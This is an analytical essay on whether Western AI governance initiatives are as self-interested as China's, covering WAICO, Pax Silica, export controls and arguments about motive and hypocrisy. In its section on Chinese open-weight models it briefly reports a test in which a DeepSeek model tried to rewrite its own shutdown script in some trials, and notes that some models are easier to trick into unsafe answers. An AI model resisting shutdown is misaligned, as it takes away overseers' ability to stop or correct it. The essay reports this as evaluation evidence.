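# Whether Western AI governance initiatives are as self-interested as China's

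## The rival initiatives and the charge of self-interest

AI governance is the laws, treaties, technical standards, trade restrictions and international organisations that governments use to try to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. China and the Western governments promote rival versions of it. "Western" here means the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and close partners such as Japan and Australia. These governments often disagree with one another, and US policy changed sharply when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

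Many critics discount China's proposals because they serve Beijing. Their argument, the motive critique, is that an initiative deserves distrust or rejection if its sponsor proposes it for its own advantage. The usual reply, the symmetry objection, is that Western initiatives also serve their sponsors, so the critique applies equally to them. The dispute matters in practice because governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have to decide which of the new bodies to join and whose rules to copy.

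### The initiatives since 2022

Eight initiatives come up repeatedly in the argument. In order of date:

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department began to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. These are export controls, meaning government limits on selling goods, software or technology to named countries or buyers. Washington has revised them many times since.
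- 18 October 2023: China's president, Xi Jinping, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), set out its principles, among them respect for national sovereignty, human control over AI and an equal right for every country to develop it.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, China included, and the EU agreed to work together on the risks of the most capable models. Later summits in the series met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.
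- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act came into force. It bans a few uses of AI outright and places duties on companies that offer AI systems in the EU, with heavier duties where the risk is higher.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature. The treaty commits its parties to keep uses of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
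- 26 July 2025: China released a thirteen-point plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The points, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) gives in full, run from data centres to safety testing and treat the United Nations as the "main channel" for global rules.
- 12 December 2025: The United States and six partners signed the declaration that launched Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF (2026)).
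- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, as People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported.

WAICO is still taking shape. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026).

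Xi announced China's initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Washington had announced new curbs on Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips the day before he spoke, as International Business Times noted. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, found the timing striking. Dates are weak evidence of motive, though. Xi made his announcement at the Belt and Road Forum, which takes months to arrange, so a chip rule issued the previous day can hardly have prompted it. The wording of China's text is better evidence, because it condemns "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and the US chip controls had by then been in force for a year.

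### The case against Beijing's motives

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* calls Beijing's efforts to shape AI norms "largely self-serving" and says they are meant to help China catch up on the technology and export illiberal values. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government founded, published the piece after Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026.

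The argument about catching up starts from China's dependence on other countries. The author quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says that China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. A country in that position gives up little by calling for openness and could gain a great deal. The author also cites Alexander Evans, a former British cyber official, who says that China needs cooperation because no country controls every layer of the technology. Evans is right, but the same applies to the United States, which relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch lithography machines. His point explains why China would want cooperation, but it doesn't distinguish China from other countries.

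China also faces a charge of hypocrisy. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The article in The Strategist describes this as a brazen attack on US technology restrictions by a government that itself treats trade, data and rare earths as matters of security.

The complaint about values is that rules designed by China would ignore human and political rights, and that developing countries that welcome Beijing's training programmes should not be fooled by the offer into accepting the rules. This would be a reason for concern even if Xi were perfectly sincere, because it is about how the rules would affect people and has little to do with what China would gain from them.

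*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), collects several experts' views on whose interests WAICO serves. Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, focuses mainly on China's rival institutions. He reads Xi's phrase "true multilateralism" as a justification for parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. States make the decisions in a multilateral body, while a multistakeholder body, such as the Internet Governance Forum, also gives companies, engineers and civic groups a place. Caster argues that China favours multilateral bodies because they fit "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space, which in practice means deference to state control of information.

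He also says WAICO can spread this influence without replacing any existing body. It can bring governments together, train officials and coordinate standards until Chinese practice looks like ordinary good practice. Its members can then promote that practice in more influential forums. Caster concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful", but he wants European governments to pay attention, partly because Serbia is a founding member of WAICO.

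Other critics see a commercial purpose. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries to adopt Chinese AI products.

A critic who doubts China's motives may reject its proposals or, more mildly, urge caution. Huang observed in 2023 that China had signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned its own practices, and that it was using statements of principle to advance its interests. Huang still recommended working with Beijing on shared dangers such as the risks from frontier models, much as democracies already did on climate and nuclear problems.

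### China's counter-charge

Chinese officials respond by criticizing the United States. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". Huang reads this as a reference to the US chip controls. Three months later the Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In 2026 Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

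In the autumn of 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the same language against two US measures. The first was a pilot project in Panama to verify the origin and custody of cargo for AI infrastructure, semiconductors and critical minerals. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that Guo, asked about the project, said exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations do not help technological progress in Latin America. The second was a US rule of 16 November requiring export licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the ground that chips were at high risk of being illegally diverted to China through those countries. Guo called the rule economic coercion, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).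 Singapore had been one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica less than a year earlier.

Some of the best evidence for this counter-charge comes from US officials. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the State Department described Pax Silica as "building coalitions, shaping markets, and advancing national interests". In a statement carried by LatestLY, it also called the coalition a "positive-sum partnership" that was not about isolating others. These descriptions are compatible, since a project can serve both its sponsor and its partners. But a government that lists national interests among its own project's aims cannot easily dismiss a rival's project for serving national interests too.

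UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also partly echoed the Chinese complaint. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He described WAICO as a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative. His objection to concentrated control would apply equally to a Shanghai organisation if China came to dominate it.

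Xi and Guo accuse the United States of seeking advantage and present China as a supplier of "international public goods". Neither says that WAICO also serves China, so theirs is not quite the symmetry objection. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison by a Chinese body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, that shows the pattern more plainly. The institute contrasts multilateral with unilateral governance and open supply chains with fragmented blocs, and it puts China on the better side of every pair. This is the motive critique with the two countries' roles reversed. A true claim of symmetry requires conceding that both sponsors stand to gain, and the people who concede this mostly work outside the two governments.

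### The objection in Western analysis

Elif Davutoğlu, a lecturer at TED University in Ankara, concedes that the same drives for control, legitimacy and influence lie behind both the American and Chinese AI plans. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and China followed with its own plan a few days later. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, published on a blog of the European Consortium for Political Research, Davutoğlu describes two very different styles, with the US plan unilateral and the Chinese plan cooperative but directed by the state. US allies also look for self-interest in American policy. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, remarks that US national security strategy treats a fragmented Europe as more manageable for US interests.

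The most useful version of this argument comes from Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, because he grants that the two powers have similar motives and still judges them differently. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in May, compares China's AI diplomacy with US policy on the early internet. From the 1990s, US diplomats promoted a deregulated internet with open flows of information and multistakeholder governance. Beijing distrusted this arrangement but had to accept it abroad, while at home it built a censorship system, the Great Firewall. Basu writes that China, "like any leading power", now wants to shape AI governance to suit its own interests, much as the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies.

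Basu is just as critical of current US policy. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made winning the AI race the US priority and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. A year later in New Delhi, the US delegation spoke of American "dominance" of the AI stack, the layers of chips, models and software on which AI services run. In Basu's reading, the diplomatic parts of the July 2025 US plan aim to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and offer no US agenda.

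Basu argues for treating China differently because its government approaches AI governance as a means of entrenching state control, whereas the liberal internet order at least made room for individual liberties. For example, a Chinese company's language model might automatically censor material on the right to protest in any country where it was used. He adds that Chinese infrastructure abroad already gives Beijing leverage over the countries that buy it, and allegedly includes backdoors for espionage. He advises developing countries to reject both China's expansion and the Trump administration's "unpredictable mercantilism" in favor of a path based on democracy and the rule of law.

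Basu compares the two countries unevenly, crediting the United States with a mix of values and profit but describing China's aim mainly as interest and control. Yet he also says that Chinese training and infrastructure programmes offer partner countries important opportunities for development, so a mixed description might fit China too. One of his factual claims is also out of date. He wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, but two months later 29 governments signed the WAICO agreement. Their signatures show that the proposal has some support, though not that the governments accept Chinese norms, which Basu thinks most of them will not adopt wholesale.

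His essay separates two questions that Beijing and its critics usually conflate. The first is whether Western efforts to govern AI are as self-interested as China's, a factual question that has to be settled government by government and initiative by initiative. The second is whether an outsider must be equally suspicious of both sides if they are equally self-interested.

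## What it means to call a governance initiative self-interested

People who call a governance initiative self-interested may mean any of four things. Suppose a government proposes a new international body for AI. A critic might claim that:

- the government benefits from the body
- it proposed the body in order to benefit
- it would not have proposed the body without that benefit
- it benefits at the expense of other countries

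Benefiting from an initiative is different from sponsoring it in order to benefit. Nearly every successful initiative benefits its sponsor. A country that hosts an organisation, for example, gains contacts and prestige even if it offered the building purely out of kindness. Sponsors in diplomacy probably have mixed motives most of the time, acting both for their own advantage and for a purpose that others share.

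It is harder to establish whether the sponsor would have acted without the benefit, because nobody can observe that case. The answer matters to prospective partners because a sponsor that acts only for the benefit will probably stop when the benefit ends. Partners should ask how long the benefit is likely to last, but the sponsor's motive doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

Calling an initiative self-interested is an objection in itself only if it means that the initiative benefits its sponsor at other countries' expense. If two rival governments agree to warn each other of serious AI accidents, and each signs purely to protect itself, nobody has grounds for complaint. Their self-interest also makes the agreement more durable, because each government has its own reason to keep it. A treaty that leaves one party worse off lasts only as long as that party stays generous or someone else keeps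 pressuring it.

AI may offer many chances for agreements of this kind. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that states with lax rules may gain a competitive edge, which tempts others to relax theirs. A common rule that stopped this could benefit them all. But each state might do even better by breaking the rule while the others kept it, so the parties also need a way to notice breaches and make believable promises. That need is one standard explanation of why states set up international organisations.

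A critic who claims that a sponsor gains by making others worse off also has to specify the baseline for that comparison. A country may be better off inside a sponsor's organisation than outside it and still do worse than it would under fairer terms. Others can also be made worse off without being wronged. For example, a company that loses customers to a cheaper rival has no grievance unless the rival cheated.

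### Hidden interests, relative gains and the question of whose interest

Some sponsors state their own interest in an initiative, as the State Department did with Pax Silica. Others, such as Xi and Guo with WAICO, don't mention it. A stated interest is easier to bargain over, and deliberately concealing one is itself a fault. But silence is poor evidence of concealment, because diplomatic texts seldom list the host's advantages, and the governments that joined WAICO are very unlikely to have thought China had none. Stating an interest doesn't excuse much either, since a government can openly announce that it means to harm a rival.

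Gains can also be absolute or relative. Suppose an agreement is worth ten units to one country and four to another. Both gain in absolute terms, but the second falls six units behind the first. This may not matter between friendly trading partners, but it might lead the second country to refuse if the two are military rivals. Realist scholars of international relations hold that the fear of falling behind obstructs a great deal of cooperation. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that this zero-sum logic may apply less to civilian AI than to military AI.

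Governments sometimes describe their aims relative to other countries. The US delegation in New Delhi spoke of "dominance" of the AI stack, which only one country can achieve. China's 2017 AI plan, which set out to enhance national competitiveness, also has a relative element. Such aims are closer to seeking gain at others' expense than simply wanting to be richer or safer is.

"China" and "the United States" also each refer to many groups. An initiative may serve a few companies, a ministry, a ruling party or most of the population, whose interests can conflict. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article on China's role in AI governance, links the interests of Chinese workers to those of the Communist Party. By one estimate, up to 100 million Chinese people may have to change jobs by 2030 because of automation. Mass unemployment would threaten social stability, on which the Party's claim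 to rule partly rests. A policy that softened the job losses would therefore serve both workers and the Party, while a rule that required chatbots to suppress criticism of the Party would serve only the Party. The article concludes that China seeks leadership in AI governance both to meet regulatory needs at home and to gain power over international norms.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and explanations of state behaviour

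*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is a well-known explanation of how groups with different interests come to support the same rule. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, Yandle found that some companies feared losing costly regulations he had expected them to oppose. He compared this to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Officials were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. In Yandle's account, regulators have interests of their own and try to limit the trouble that mistakes, enforcement and angry legislators cause them.

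Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that durable social regulation needs both moral and commercial supporters. The moral supporters give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the commercial supporters help pay for the politics. He added that commercial supporters care most about the details. Bootleggers, for example, wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would have opposed a ban on Sunday drinking. Similarly, the US Clean Air Act of 1977 required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. This wasn't necessary for cleaner air, but it protected mines in the eastern United States that produced high-sulphur coal. Anyone looking for private interests in an AI rule can likewise check where its details depart from what its stated purpose requires.

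Yandle also applied the idea to governments. In negotiations over the 1997 Kyoto climate protocol, the European Union resisted emissions trading that would have made compliance cheaper for the United States. Yandle concluded that the EU had become a bootlegger, using a moral cause to raise a rival's costs. This is plausible, but he doesn't consider that European leaders could have doubted whether purchased credits would represent real cuts in emissions. He also wrote that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". If so, finding a bootlegger behind an initiative is little evidence of whether the initiative is good. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another regulatory economist, likewise found the pattern universal, though the moral argument that wins varies greatly from one US administration to the next.

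Tallberg and colleagues group a related set of explanations from international relations under power, interests and ideas. Explanations from power hold that strong states design rules to favour themselves. Proponents cite the EU's attempt to use the size of its market to turn its own AI law into a global standard. Explanations from interests start with problems that states share and can solve better together. Explanations from ideas emphasise norms, such as a belief in human rights, that shape what governments want. All three can be true of one initiative, so a critic who explains WAICO by power and the Council of Europe's AI convention by ideas should test each explanation on both.

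### Four tests

Nobody can observe a government's motives directly, so a fair comparison has to rely on evidence that outsiders can check. Four useful tests apply equally to Beijing, Washington, London and Brussels.

The simplest way to judge whether an initiative is self-interested is to read its sponsor's own documents, especially those written for its officials and legislators. An admission of self-interest is fairly strong evidence, while a profession of goodwill is weak evidence, because a self-interested sponsor can easily make one too. Even admissions should be discounted somewhat, since a minister who wants money from a legislature may exaggerate what the nation will gain. Documents also rarely show how much each aim mattered, or whether the sponsor would have acted on one of them alone.

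Another test is what the sponsor gives up. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a sponsor with other aims would find it too expensive. Suppose a reputation for good faith is worth *B* to any sponsor, and that a particular concession costs a sincere sponsor *s* and an insincere one *i*. The concession tells them apart only if

*s* < *B* < *i*.

Letting foreign inspectors into national AI laboratories could be evidence that a government is sincere about a treaty, because a government that meant to keep the treaty could tolerate inspections that would be ruinous for one that meant to cheat. Paying for a summit wouldn't be, because both kinds of government would happily pay. Even a large expense doesn't prove benevolence, since states also spend heavily to get ahead of rivals, and US chip controls cost American firms sales whether their purpose is security or advantage.

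It also matters whether the terms bind the sponsor, which depends on whether the duties apply to the sponsor as well as to others, whether anyone outside its control can find it in breach, and how easily it can change the terms or leave. Binding terms limit what the sponsor can do, which is valuable to partners whatever its motive, but they don't show why it accepted them. A powerful country may gladly accept a strict rule that it already meets and its competitors don't. Non-binding terms don't prove bad faith. Governments often start with a declaration because they can't yet agree on a treaty.

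The most revealing test of self-interest is whether a sponsor applies its rule when doing so goes against its interests. Sincere and cynical sponsors behave identically as long as following the rule also benefits them, and observers may wait years for a clear case where it doesn't. A government that makes one exception has shown that its rule has limits, but it may have had a good reason that it would also accept from other governments.

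### A hard case: Chinese open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. The leading US companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to the models. Chinese developers decide whether to release their weights, but Beijing permits the releases and has made openness part of its diplomacy, so the interests of both the developers and the government are relevant.

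China's open-weight releases benefit universities and start-ups, which get capable models cheaply and can run them on their own machines. The releases also hurt American companies. In the collection of expert views from CEIAS, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues that China wants open-weight systems to become the global default and so erode its American rivals' market share and pricing power. China would gain at those rivals' expense, but through price competition, which also benefits customers.

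Other drawbacks are more troubling. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews, describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's safety filters and 12% with them. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. Any resulting harm could affect people who never chose to use the model.

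In July 2026 Xi urged countries to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading that line alone, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. DeepSeek's stated reasons for publishing weights are academic research, economic innovation and outside scrutiny of its models. Analysts such as García Herrero say the releases are meant to undercut American prices. That is a reasonable inference from the releases' effects, but the public statements don't establish it.

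Chinese companies that release their models openly appear to sacrifice a lot. García Herrero observes that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download, and that investors have sold Chinese technology shares even as the models improved. But Webster gives reasons to think the sacrifice is smaller than it looks. Open releases attract investment and talent, and companies short of chips would struggle to serve many customers while training their next models. A company that cared only about its market position might well make the same choice, so the apparent sacrifice is weak evidence of generosity.

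The Communist Party doesn't risk much either. Webster thinks officials are confident that identity checks and surveillance would expose anyone who tried to use an open model to organise dissent, and the models have some political restrictions built into their weights.

**Whether the terms bind them.** A developer can't take back a model it has published, because copies stay on other people's computers. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but nothing comparable covers the next model. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, open to public comment until 15 November. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official notice, exempts technology that is already public but requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies at once.

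The proposal is milder than it sounds because new open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences, as the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026) explained in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Within days, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke judged in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. The commerce ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members. This would make some access to Chinese technology a benefit of membership, which Beijing could later reduce.

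One test of self-interest is whether a country stays open when openness hurts it. Openness will hurt China most if its companies overtake the Americans and have something unique to give away. That hasn't happened yet, though officials have prepared for it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that by July, the month of Xi's speech, Chinese authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

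The October proposal suggests several motives. It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, which fits the ministry's stated concern for security. It would also restrict the export of methods for making solar panels, and the more obvious explanation there is protecting an industrial lead. In an interview published by CCTV News as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that all these technologies had growing uses in sensitive fields, that other major economies controlled them too, and that the measures targeted no particular country. Washington also defends its chip controls on security grounds, and Xi had complained in July about governments that overstretch the idea of national security.

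DeepSeek published its own AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. It will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can release a model under standard procedures if the model is weaker than the best open model in these areas. If the model matches the best closed models in any of them, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after documenting a margin of safety. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) questions whether voluntary commitments like this will hold when safety and profit conflict.

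Motives are also hard to judge when safety and profit are both reasons for the same decision. The most capable models are the most dangerous to release and also the most valuable to keep private. American companies' closed models raise the same problem, since private weights keep the safety filters in place and also protect prices. DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full safety analyses, so outsiders may not be able to tell why it withholds a model. A clearer case would be a model that led the world in mathematics, say, but scored low in all four areas of risk. DeepSeek's policy would let it publish those weights under standard procedures, so if it kept them private, commercial advantage would be the likelier reason.

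## Does criticism of Beijing's motives prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something its proponent rejects. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The same reasoning would rule out disbelieving in Bigfoot, since nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either. According to the symmetry objection, China's critics make this mistake, because if serving its sponsor is enough to discredit WAICO, it is also enough to discredit Pax Silica and the EU AI Act.

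The charge of proving too much shows that an argument has a fault, but not where. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three possibilities: a premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, or the premises support it too weakly to settle the matter. One of his examples is the medieval theologian Anselm's argument that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo replied that the same argument would prove the existence of a perfect island. His reply doesn't show whether the mistake is in Anselm's premises or in his logic.

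People who criticise China's motives may be making any of three arguments, and only one of them proves too much as it stands.

### A selfish motive makes a bad proposal

The crudest version of the motive critique is:

1. China proposed WAICO for its own advantage.
2. Any proposal that a government makes for its own advantage is a bad proposal.
3. Therefore WAICO is a bad proposal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so if it is wrong, one of them must be false. Premise 2 is the obvious one to doubt, because armies often agree to ceasefires when they are running out of soldiers, and those ceasefires still save civilians. Anyone who accepts the premise must also condemn Pax Silica, whose stated aim is to advance US national interests, so no US official can consistently rely on the premise.

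An argument proves too much only for people who reject what else it implies, so a critic could answer the charge by condemning both initiatives. Basu comes close to this. He rejects both powers' approaches, though he relies on their behavior as well as their selfishness. But even a critic who distrusted every great power would have to explain what was wrong with the ceasefires.

The underlying mistake is the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim or proposal only by where it came from. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study found that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign donations instead, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make it right. Similarly, the sales that American firms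 lose to chip controls don't show that the controls are good policy.

This mistake is closely related to the circumstantial ad hominem, dismissing what people say because it suits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that pollution from their own factories is within the law. The studies may be sound even though they suit the industrialists, and a sceptic would do better to check the measurements.

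Klement allows that the origin of a belief can count against it if the process that produced it is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Wishful thinking doesn't usually qualify, because it is only unreliable and will sometimes be right by luck. To use this argument against a government's proposal, a critic would have to show that self-interested governments mostly propose harmful things.

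A selfish motive is more plausibly a bad sign in some kinds of initiative than in others. A government that wants 29 countries to sign an agreement has to offer the others something, which rules out many of the worst proposals. It can restrict its own exports without the consent of the countries affected. By this reasoning, a selfish motive would be a worse sign in a US chip rule than in WAICO. But consent offers limited protection, because a government might willingly sign an agreement that hurts its own dissidents.

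None of the critics quoted earlier relies only on the crude version. Whether The Strategist's complaint about human and political rights is valid, for example, depends on the content of the rules.

### Doubting the sponsor's assurances

A milder version of the critique is about whether to believe what China says:

1. Chinese officials present WAICO as a public good for all countries.
2. China would gain from being believed whether or not this is true.
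3. An assurance is weak evidence if the speaker would gain from being believed either way.
4. Therefore the officials' assurance is weak evidence that WAICO will be good for all countries.

This argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that facts about a speaker may be relevant to testimony, which listeners have to take on trust, but not to the strength of an argument, which they can assess for themselves. If Xi argued that countries without data centres would fall behind, his motives would have no bearing on whether he was right, but they would matter a great deal if he promised that China would never use WAICO to promote Chinese companies.

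The criticism shows that prospective members need better evidence than Beijing's assurance, such as the organisation's written terms, but not that the assurance is false. The same reasoning applies to the State Department's assurance that Pax Silica isn't about isolating others. That doesn't mean the criticism proves too much, because a government in Nairobi or Jakarta would be sensible to discount both assurances.

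Critics who want to discount China's word more than America's need another premise, most naturally about the two governments' records. Huang's example of the UNESCO declaration on surveillance is evidence of this kind. But the US record isn't perfect either. The November chip rule covered Singapore even though Singapore was a member of Pax Silica. Joining Pax Silica may never have implied an exemption from export controls, so this isn't a clear breach of faith, but a country considering membership would want to know about it.

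### Predicting how the sponsor will use the institution

Critics can also treat a motive as a clue to future conduct. Caster's worries about WAICO fit this pattern:

1. China wants other countries to accept state control of information as normal.
2. A sponsor will use an organisation to pursue its aims as far as the organisation's rules and members let it.
3. WAICO's rules and members would let China pursue this aim.
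4. Therefore China will probably use WAICO to spread state control of information.

The outcome would be bad because people would lose access to information, and the motive only helps to predict that outcome, so this argument doesn't imply that selfish proposals are bad. Calling China selfish predicts very little, because a selfish sponsor that wanted a good reputation might run excellent training programmes. The critic has to name a particular aim and produce evidence of it from official documents or past behaviour.

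Premise 3 matters most for comparing initiatives, because a sponsor with bad aims can do little harm through a body it doesn't control. Even good aims may get worse when a sponsor's leaders change.

The argument also applies to the United States. The US delegation's talk of "dominance" in New Delhi suggests that Washington might use Pax Silica to keep its partners dependent on American technology if the terms allow it. Anyone who takes the prediction about WAICO seriously should take this one seriously too, though comparing the aims and terms could still show that one deserves more confidence than the other.

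### The symmetry objection under the same test

The symmetry objection deserves equally close treatment. In its strongest form, it is:

1. Western initiatives serve their sponsors, just as China's do.
2. If two initiatives both serve their sponsors, any criticism of one sponsor's motives applies equally to the other's.
3. Therefore any criticism of China's motives applies equally to the Western governments'.
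4. The Western governments' motives are no reason to distrust their initiatives.
5. Therefore China's motives are no reason to distrust its initiatives.

Premise 1 is easy to defend if "serve" means "benefit". It is more doubtful if it means Western governments act only for their own advantage, a claim that would need separate evidence for each initiative. Premise 4 is also doubtful, and a critic who distrusts both sides will reject it.

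The main problem is premise 2. It is true of the crude critique, which relies only on the fact that the sponsor acts for its own advantage, but it would be absurd as a general rule. A family doctor and a man who sells fake cancer cures both want to be paid. By premise 2, patients couldn't hold the quack's greed against him unless they held the doctor's fees against her. Yet patients have good reason to treat the two differently, because the desire for money is more dangerous in someone whom nobody can hold to account. The doctor can lose her licence if she harms people for money, while the quack has no licence to lose and can move on to the next town.

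The strong form of the symmetry objection therefore also proves too much. If it were right, nobody could justifiably trust one self-interested party more than another, even when choosing a bank or a builder.

### When hypocrisy matters

In diplomacy, the objection is often an accusation of hypocrisy. Logicians call this tu quoque, Latin for "you too", answering a criticism by charging the critic with the same fault. Textbooks usually class it as a fallacy, but *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) argues that it is sometimes relevant. In the paper's main example, a father tells his son not to smoke because smoking is addictive and unhealthy, and the son replies that his father smokes too. The reply doesn't show that smoking is safe, but it raises doubt about whether the father believes his own advice, and people who don't believe what they say lose their authority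 on the subject. So hypocrisy is evidence about a speaker's sincerity and authority, and not directly about whether the speaker is right.

Aikin adds three conditions:

- **Similar circumstances.** A child who complains that daddy stays up later has no case, because young children need more sleep.
- **Regular conduct.** A vegetarian who once gives in to a plate of ribs is weak-willed but may be entirely sincere.
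- **Closeness in time.** An atheist isn't a hypocrite for having been an altar boy decades ago.

The Strategist's accusation that Xi was hypocritical about overstretching national security meets at least two of these conditions. His government already had an established practice of invoking national security broadly, and it proposed new AI export controls three months after his speech. It is less clear that the circumstances are similar, since Beijing would presumably say that its controls don't overstretch national security. Even if the accusation is correct, it only gives people a reason to doubt that Xi cares about the principle. It doesn't show that the principle is wrong or that US chip controls are justified.

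The same conditions apply to American officials who warn other countries about self-interested Chinese institutions. Washington has restricted chip exports since 2022, so if the controls are meant to secure an advantage, its pursuit of advantage is sustained and recent. American internet diplomacy in the 1990s is weak evidence of how sincere officials are in 2026. Whether the circumstances are similar depends on the exact warning. Pax Silica is plainly a similar case if officials tell countries to avoid any body that benefits its sponsor, but if the warning is about bodies that a single government controls, the similarity depends on who controls Pax Silica.

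The accusation must also apply to the critic. Caster works for ARTICLE 19, which doesn't impose export controls. Aikin does consider cases where a critic relies on someone else's authority, as when one person cites Al Gore on global warming and another objects that Gore travels by plane. American hypocrisy would damage Caster's case in this way only if he were relying on the US government's word. Hypocrisy would matter less if he gave evidence that others could check, although Aikin notes that an insincere speaker may well have cherry-picked the evidence.

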